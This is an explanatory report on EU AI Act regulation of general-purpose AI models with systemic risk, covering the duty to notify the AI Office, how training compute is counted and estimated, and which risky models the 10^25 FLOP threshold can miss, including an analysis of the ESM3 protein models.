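# How the EU AI Office learns about general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

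## What is the AI Office, and which models must it keep track of?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. It covers both AI systems and AI models. A system is something people use, such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained component inside it. Many companies can build their own systems on the same model.

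Enforcement follows that division, in an arrangement that Marcelin (2026), in the European Parliament briefing *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes as hybrid. National authorities check most AI systems, under rules that grow stricter with the risk of the use. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, alone supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. Marcelin's examples, from March 2026, are OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3.

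The Commission does this work through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence. Under the definitions in the European Commission's edition of *Article 3*, any reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission, so the Office's formal decisions are Commission decisions. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page as of May 2026, the Office had more than 125 staff in six units. One unit is called AI Safety. Others work on robotics, health and the wider use of AI in Europe, so only part of the staff oversees the most capable models.

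### Why the Commission supervises alone

Article 88 of the Act (RGPD's online edition) gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the task to the AI Office. A national market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale in its country, cannot enforce these rules against the company behind a model, but it may ask the Commission to use its powers when the authority needs help with its own work.

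Lawmakers centralised supervision to make the best use of expertise gathered at EU level, according to the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 162*). Central supervision also has an advantage over the approach in the EU's data protection law, which is enforced through 27 national systems, with slow and uneven results (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The national side of the AI Act has also started slowly. Member states had to name their contact points by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 Marcelin found only eight of 27 on the Commission's list.

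A drawback of having a single supervisor is that no other authority can enforce Chapter V if the Office misses something about a model. Since August 2026, the Office has also supervised AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

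### Models, providers and release

Under Article 3, a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This definition has no precise cutoff, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of these steps used in training. Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large body of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP.

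Other facts about a model can override the rule. A model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather is outside the category even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, because its range of tasks is too narrow. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

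The provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model and wherever it has its headquarters. A provider outside the EU must generally appoint a representative inside it. A developer who uploads a model to someone else's online repository remains the provider. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that a significant change uses more than a third of the original training compute.

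Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of business, for money or for free. This covers more than public launches. The Commission's examples include first offering access through an API (an interface through which other companies' software can call the model), through a cloud service or as a download. Copying the model onto one customer's own servers also counts. Purely internal use counts if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU.

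A company can also clearly and unequivocally exclude its model from the EU. If a customer elsewhere then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the Commission regards the customer as the model's provider.

The rules are less clear about models that have not yet been released. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Yet the European Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it acquires its general abilities, and expects the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess risks throughout that life. A model still being tested inside a laboratory therefore seems to be outside the definition but already within the period of supervision.

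### When a model poses systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Office receives the technical documentation only if it asks for it. The Office may therefore see very little about an ordinary model.

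If a model counts as posing systemic risk, its provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and misuse. These duties apply even if the model is open-source.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that companies build on it. For example, a widely used model that gives every customer the ability to break into computer networks might pose such a risk. The European Commission's examples are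 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. This measure is relative, and the European Commission expects the bar to rise as models improve, so a model can be among the most advanced at release and fall behind a year or two later.

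*Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, sets out two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk class. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Commission is supposed to judge with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Because these measures take time to settle, lawmakers added a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

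The compute threshold is practical because a company can estimate the figure while it is still planning the training. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The threshold is also fixed while the definition is relative, so as developers spend more on training, reaching 10^25 FLOP becomes a weaker sign that a model is at the front of the field. The Commission can amend the figure, and must do so when necessary to keep up with the technology. The July 2026 text of the Act still has 10^25, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

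The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The model need not have reached the compute threshold. The Commission applies criteria from an annex to the Act, and it can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a reasoned warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

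The duties also start at different times. Above the threshold, they apply as soon as the model meets the condition, without a Commission decision, but after a designation of this kind they apply only once the Commission informs the provider. The Commission therefore has to know enough about a model below the threshold to designate it before the provider owes any of the extra information. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, also requires the Commission to publish a list of all systemic-risk models and keep it current, though it may withhold trade secrets and other confidential material.

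### Duties first, powers a year later

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, on 2 August 2026. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets out when each part of the Act took effect. Chapter V, which contains the duties, applied from August 2025. The article on fines and the chapter containing the powers to demand information, evaluate models and require corrective measures applied from August 2026, the general start date for the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, moved the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms.

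Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this extension to the model's whole life, and counts anything the provider later develops from the same pre-training run as the same model. A version released in 2026 could therefore fall under the 2027 deadline if it came from the same pre-training run as a model the provider already had on the market in early 2025.

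During the first year, the law bound providers, but the Office could not enforce it. The Commission expected any company that was training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025, for later release, to notify it within two weeks. The Office received information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Most of the relevant companies had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that providers can use to show that they meet their obligations. The Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

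The Office could not fine companies or compel them to hand over documents or open models for testing. From August 2025, the Commission did have one formal power, to designate a model as posing systemic risk, because designation belongs to Chapter V. After designating a model, it would still have had to rely on the provider's cooperation to learn more about it.

Christoph describes the change of August 2026 as a move from informal engagement to compulsion. Three weeks later, on 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI). Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, calls the earlier supervision very cooperative, which is a judgement from the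 providers' perspective. The European Commission still describes dialogue as its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

### The channels to the Office

The rules on who must report what, and when, determine whether the Office learns of a risky model before or after its release. Companies send their filings through a secure platform, EU SEND. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists these filings as notifications, incident reports and the safety documents that signatories of the Code produce. Companies that have not signed the Code are supposed to explain how they comply by other means. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent of them.

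National authorities, the scientific panel and downstream providers (companies that build a model into their own systems) can also alert the Office, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a public guide to the Act. Downstream providers must give their names when they complain, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but people who work with a model's provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

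Of these messages, the Act requires a provider to send only the notification and the serious incident report without being asked. The others depend on a request, a voluntary code or someone's decision to speak up.

| Channel | Who sends the information | What sets it off | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Provider | Training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or the provider learns that it will | Yes, within two weeks |
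| Safety framework and Model Report | Signatory of the Code | Commitments under the Code | Only for companies that choose to sign |
| Explanation of other means of compliance | Provider outside the Code | The decision not to follow the Code | The Commission expects it |
| Documents and answers | Provider | A request for information | Yes, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Access to the model | Provider | A Commission decision to evaluate it | Yes, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
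| Serious incident report | Provider of a systemic-risk model | A serious incident | Yes, without undue delay |
| Qualified alert | Scientific panel | Suspicion of a concrete risk at EU level, or of an unlisted systemic-risk model | No |
| Complaint | Downstream provider | A suspected breach by the model's provider | No |
| Whistleblower report | Person who works with a provider | A possible breach of the Act | No |
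| Request to use the Commission's powers | National authority | Need for help with its own supervision | No |

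## When must a developer tell the Commission that it is training such a model?

Under Article 52(1) of the Act, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at the latest, once its model meets the condition for systemic risk. The two weeks can start when the condition "is met" or when "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has its figures ready but waits thirteen days may already be late, because two weeks is only the outer limit.

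In practice, whether a model meets the condition depends on its training compute. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company must notify the Commission in only two cases, unless the Commission adds further benchmarks. The first is when its model's training compute passes, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP. The second is when it modifies someone else's systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the 10^25 threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to a Commission FAQ. A provider below these limits need not notify the Commission, even if its model is highly capable.

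### Notice before training starts

The second starting point exists because training on this scale takes planning. In recital 112 of the Act (reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), lawmakers reasoned that companies allocate compute in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. The Commission's guidelines go further and expect the provider to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run starts, since the planning comes before that run.

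If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify within two weeks. If it is below, the provider should track actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify if the total passes or is going to pass the threshold. On this reading, the moment when the condition "is met" matters mainly when the provider unexpectedly uses more compute, for example by extending a run or later training the model much further than planned.

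A provider could object that planning a training run is not the same as knowing that the model will pass the threshold, since runs fail and companies cut them short or move the chips to another project. Article 52(1) gives this objection some support because it refers to what is known, while the Commission asks whether the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold. The recital supports the Commission's reading, since it explains that providers can know because they allocate compute in advance. The Commission seems to have the better argument, but the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

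*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission text on the change of August 2026, again ties notification to the moment when providers "know they are developing one of the most advanced models". The Commission's *General FAQ* says the duty covers models that are to be placed on the EU market, so a company that trains a model purely for research may not have to notify.

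### What counts towards the total

The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to cumulative training compute. Lawmakers meant this to cover the activities that improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, generating synthetic data (training material that software produces) and fine-tuning (later training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour). As a general rule, the Commission expects a provider to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to identify general-purpose models, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

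The guidelines apply the rule to particular cases as follows.

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the provider throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
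| Exploratory research and failed experiments, which improve the model only through what people learn | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The compute used to generate synthetic data counts even if the data is later discarded, because the provider needed it to find the good samples. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to include the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other data on the public internet.

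The exemption for distillation is harder to reconcile with the general rule, because a new model can get much of its ability from its parent. If the parent generates private training data for the new model, the compute used to generate that data counts, but the compute used to train the parent does not. This is one way a capable model can stay under the threshold.

Training after release also counts toward the threshold, because all versions from one pre-training run count as one model. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it six months later. The model would then pass the threshold. Unless the company had planned the extra training from the start, the Commission would receive its first notification after the model's release.

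### Two ways of estimating it

Providers may choose their own method, and the guidelines describe two common ones. An international pool of experts did some of the preparatory work for the guidelines. The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the pool from September 2024 to June 2025, and one of the pool's six reports covers compute thresholds (JRC, 2025).

The hardware method multiplies four numbers: how many chips the provider uses, how many seconds they run, the peak speed of each chip, and the average share of that speed the chips reach. One of the Commission's examples is a language model whose training took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The peak speed of an H100 is 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips average half of that, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

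The other method starts from the design of the model and counts the operations directly. For large language models of the usual "dense" kind, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token needs a separate count.

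Under either method, every operation counts the same regardless of numerical precision, so a company cannot lower its total by switching to faster, less precise arithmetic.

The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. Providers should also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin makes sense for a forecast, but it means that a model estimated to fall just below the threshold could exceed it. A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could use up to 1.04 × 10^25. It would then have to notice the difference during training and notify the Commission at that point.

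### A worked example

If a company plans to train a dense language model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if the true figure were 30% lower, it would be above the threshold.

The company has 20,000 chips, each effectively running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or roughly 40% of an H100's peak. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP per day. The run takes 26 days and passes 10^25 FLOP on day 15. Suppose also that the company settled its plan and made its estimate three weeks before the run started.

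| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The company estimates 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 21 days before the run |
| Last day for notice, counted from the estimate | 7 days before the run |
| Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP | Day 15 |
| Pre-training ends | Day 26 |
| Last day for notice, counted from the crossing | Day 29 |

Notice is due before training begins if the deadline is counted from the company's estimate, but five weeks later, about three days after pre-training has ended, if it is counted from when the model crosses the threshold. If the company made its estimate only the day before the run, the earlier deadline would move to day 14, still just before the model crosses the threshold.

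The counting rules can shift these dates. Suppose that, before the run, the company used a model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens of private synthetic data and kept only the best trillion for training. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 2.2 × 10^25. The run would now pass the threshold on day 9, and notice counted from the crossing would be due on day 23, before pre-training ended. For a smaller model, the same addition could decide whether the company has to notify at all, for example by raising a planned total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.2 × 10^25.

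For much larger models, it matters less when the notice period starts. With 100,000 of the same chips, a model that needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP would pass the threshold on day 3 of an 87-day run. Even if the notice period started then, notice would be due by day 17. The risk that the Commission hears only after pre-training is therefore greatest for models that end up not far above the threshold, and for short runs on very many chips.

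Developers also normally fine-tune and test a model between pre-training and release, which tends to take weeks or months. In the example, even a notification on day 29 would probably reach the Office before the public could use the model.

### What the notification contains

A notification must include the information needed to show that the condition is met. For a model above the threshold, the Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The company in the example could report 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, state the number of parameters and tokens, and explain that it used the formula for dense models.

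From the notification, the Office learns that the model exists or soon will, who is developing it and roughly how large the effort is. It does not learn what the model can do, because two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in ability, depending on the data and training methods. The Commission's two items also don't cover dangerous capabilities, safety tests or safeguards.

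If the developer notifies the Commission before the training run, as the Commission wants, there is no model to test yet. Early notice gives the Office time to prepare, contact the developer and ask about its plans, but at that stage even the developer can only forecast the result.

Article 52 also contains no general duty to notify the Commission again if the model turns out stronger than expected or later training makes it much more capable. A company that releases several versions from the same pre-training run under new names needs to notify the Commission only once. The Commission chose this broad definition of a model because it found no good way to separate small changes from large ones. It concedes that telling whether a release is a new model may require non-public technical details.

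### Arguing that the model is an exception

Under Article 52(2), a provider can contest the classification by submitting arguments with its notification. It has to show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model poses no systemic risk.

The main route is to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider should submit what it knows about the model's abilities, including benchmark results. If training has not finished, the provider can submit forecasts, for instance based on how performance improved with size across smaller versions. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects the model's capabilities, such as its design, its number of parameters, its training data and techniques, the tools it is likely to use, and how much text it can handle at once.

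A provider that contests the classification therefore has to tell the Office far more about its model than one that accepts it, so the most detailed notifications may be about models that their developers don't think pose systemic risk.

The Commission then judges whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A company that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, when the leading models use many times more, has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one whose model is close to the most advanced.

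The Commission does not accept planned safeguards, such as making a model refuse dangerous requests or restricting who can use it, as a reason to leave the model out of the systemic-risk class. In its view, such measures reduce a risk that the model still poses, and the provider must keep assessing and reducing that risk. This position makes practical sense because the duty to maintain safeguards follows from the classification, so a provider that avoided classification by promising safeguards would not be under that duty. Safeguards can also fail, or the company may remove them. The provider can still rely on its safeguards later to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

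In principle, a provider could also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The guidelines rule out safeguards as a reason and give no example of a reason that would qualify.

The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its answer. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider has the right to respond and to see the file. The Commission may consider new information that the provider sends after the notification, which helps a company whose first benchmark results were only forecasts.

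A rejection confirms the classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if it becomes clear that the information behind the decision was seriously incomplete, wrong or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. For example, if a provider won its exemption by forecasting modest benchmark scores and the finished model scored far higher, it would have to notify the Commission again.

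### Filing, and the missing list

Providers, or their representatives in the EU, have to use the EU SEND platform to file notifications and any arguments against the classification. According to the European Commission, the platform protects the confidentiality of submissions and ensures that documents are authentic and unaltered. The AI Office also offers technical guidance on submitting files and an explanatory notice for the template. It encourages close informal contact during training, so a provider may well have spoken to the Office's staff before filing.

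The public side of this process is much harder to follow. Article 52(6), in the European Commission's edition, sets no deadline for first publishing the public list of systemic-risk models. No official list seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the Commission does not seem to have published how many notifications it has received. In its account of the first year, it says only that the Office has "received information" from providers. In September 2026, the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the German technology site heise.

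The exception for confidential information could justify omitting a model from a published list while a company is still training it in secret, but it is a weak reason to withhold the names of models that companies already advertise. Without a published list, outside researchers and business customers cannot check whether a well-known model is missing from the Commission's records.

The scattered evidence on numbers comes from journalists. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. The number of notifications could be considerably lower, because several releases can belong to one model and older models have a longer deadline, August 2027.

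There are also signs that companies have been reluctant to share information. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that, in March 2026, an AI Office official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant. The official's example was the mandatory summary of training data, so the remark does not prove that notifications were missing. In the April 2026 version of its FAQ, the Commission describes notification as one of the straightforward duties and says it expects providers to comply "without any further delay". This wording would be consistent with some notifications being overdue.

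If the Commission finds out about a systemic-risk model that its provider should have notified, it can designate the model itself. The provider's duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and since August 2026 the Commission can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission may not find out, because often only the developer knows the number of chips, the length of the run and the amount of training data, and the model may not yet have any users who could draw attention to it.

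## Which risky models can the compute threshold miss?

A developer that trains a model with less than 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. Lawmakers accepted this gap because training compute has practical advantages over other signs of risk. They also let the Commission designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

### The case for compute

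Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training, so a compute threshold can give the AI Office earlier notice than a rule based on test results, which requires a model to test. Compute is also harder to dispute. Test scores depend on which tasks the testers choose, how they phrase the questions and which tools they let the model use, whereas two engineers with the same chip records should arrive at similar totals.

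Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which the European Commission considers another advantage because the law then needs only one threshold.

The threshold also exempts most developers from the extra duties. According to the European Commission's early 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

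That group is growing. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold, though many of them will be well behind the best ones. Their developers will have extra paperwork and the Office will have more files to read, but the Office will at least know that these models exist.

### How a capable model can stay below the threshold

More than five months before the duties began, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as weaknesses of the threshold. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, counts as training but can add a lot of ability for the compute it uses.

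Better training methods have a similar effect across the whole field. If they halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024 would take 10^25 in 2026 and 5 × 10^24 in 2027. The 2027 model could help an attacker just as much as the 2024 one, but its developer would not have to notify anyone.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, and the 2027 model may no longer be among them. The European Commission expects the systemic-risk class to change, partly because society may adapt to stronger models. This expectation is reasonable if defences improve as quickly as the methods spread. But a model that was dangerous in 2024 remains dangerous in 2027 if hospitals and power companies still have the same weak networks.

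Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed to train them. If a model uses 40 billion parameters per token and learns from 15 trillion tokens, its training takes about 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, even if it has several hundred billion parameters in total.

Distillation lets a developer pass on a large model's abilities to a smaller one with much less compute. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 200 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The parent then generates 5 trillion tokens of private training text, which takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on this text, which takes another 2.1 × 10^24. Under the Commission's counting rules, the smaller model's total is 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold, because the parent's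 own training does not count.

If the company also sells the parent in the EU, the Office should have a notification for it and can ask about smaller versions. If the company uses the parent only internally, it might argue that it is not releasing any model above the threshold. The Commission could answer that the company needs the parent to provide its product, and that the Commission treats this kind of internal use as release. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), smaller variants of a general-purpose model also count as general-purpose, but that status alone brings only the ordinary duties.

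Users can also get better answers from a finished model by giving it more computation when it answers. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. A hundred attempts at a hard problem, with 100,000 tokens of reasoning each, take about 2 × 10^18. The repeated attempts may solve problems that the single short answer would not, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases. The European Commission accepts that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts.

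### Harm from ordinary models with many users

A model can do widespread harm without being especially capable. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the AI Act with financial regulation, where systemic risk means failures that spread from one institution to the next. If many employers and banks use the same modest model to judge applicants, a bias in that model could affect decisions across the economy. A far stronger model with few users might do less damage. The paper warns that the compute threshold can miss small systems inside critical infrastructure while catching large models that society hardly relies on.

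Their objection applies to the Act's definition of systemic risk as well as to the compute threshold. Article 3 ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, so even a perfect measure of ability would miss harms from the wide use of less advanced ones. They think the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, identifies systemic risk better. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

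Such a rule would help with popular models, but the Office would hear about them later. A company can estimate its compute before training but can't count users until after release.

### The ESM3 case

Specialised models raise another difficulty, because they may not be general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. The three models have 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, but the two larger ones are available only through an API with safety filters.

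Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They based these estimates on the model's documentation, not on experiments. They acknowledge that an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory, and that other researchers doubt that today's biological tools add much real-world risk. But they argue that making several steps easier can raise the chance of success even if no single tool covers every step.

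Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Commission could designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk despite its low compute, provided that ESM3 counts as a general-purpose model. Their argument rests on Article 51(1)(b), which lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. One of the criteria for this, in Annex XIII of the Act, gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. ESM3 handles such sequences and is among the leading models for protein design. The Act's preamble also lists lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk.

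That condition is the weak point because Article 3 requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but doesn't specify whether tasks within one field are enough. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their structure, find sequences that fit a given structure and label a protein's function. A biologist may see these as distinct tasks, while someone comparing ESM3 with a chatbot may see them all as protein modelling.

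Some official texts support the broader view. According to the Act's preamble, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), should count as general. The European Commission also accepted in its early 2025 answers that a model built to be particularly good at tasks in one domain can have significant generality.

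But the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model. Their rule of thumb mainly covers models that generate language, because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. Qureshi and colleagues take this to mean human language, which ESM3 does not produce. The guidelines also exclude models built specifically for "physical systems" if they can only do a narrow set of tasks.

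Qureshi and colleagues therefore conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. But the European Commission can make an exception and treat a model that fails the rule of thumb as general-purpose if it is in fact general and can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission could use this exception for ESM3, although it would have to explain why protein design is broad enough when weather forecasting is not. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but that does not establish that ESM3 is general-purpose, because lawmakers may have been thinking of a general model that can also read DNA.

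Qureshi and colleagues also probably give the wrong compute figure for the smallest version. They report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, but the usual formula gives 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11), or about 6.5 × 10^21. To reach the published figure, EvolutionaryScale would have had to train on that data about 165 times. The formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest version, so the published figure probably belongs to that one.

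This weakens their case for the downloadable model, the version that worries them most. That model seems to have been trained with far less than even 10^23 FLOP, the rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models. The largest version probably exceeds that level, but EvolutionaryScale controls access to it and filters its use.

Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "general-purpose" and then revise its guidelines to match. Lawmakers could also amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose, which would be more robust but slower. Other laws, such as export controls, could cover some of the same risk. None of these measures would recall copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.

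### How designation works

Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Annex XIII, which lists seven criteria. The Commission weighs them together, and a model does not have to meet them all. Outsiders can check some of them, but the provider holds much of the evidence.

| Criterion | What the Commission could learn without the provider's help |
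|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Easy to check for downloadable models, often secret for others |
| Quality or size of the training data | Little beyond the provider's public summary |
| Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use | Rough estimates from public information |
| Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Usually clear from the released product |
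| Test results, including autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools | Anyone with access can run tests after release |
| Reach in the EU market | Little, unless the provider publishes customer numbers |
| Number of registered end users | Little, unless the provider publishes it |

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must still decide whether to put the model in the systemic-risk class.

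The Commission could learn about a model from a qualified alert by the scientific panel, and also from published test results, press reports, customer complaints or an employee's tip. Most of these other sources become useful only once people outside the company can use the model. Before release, a whistleblower or an open conversation with the developer may be the only realistic source for a model below the threshold. The Office can ask for technical documentation only once it knows which company to ask.

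The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider, but no earlier than six months after the decision. Under Article 52(5), in the European Commission's edition, the request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. A provider could, for example, show that newer models have advanced so far that its own is no longer comparable. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

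As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have announced any designation, and there is no good evidence that it has made one. An unannounced designation is hard to rule out because there is no public list of systemic-risk models.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

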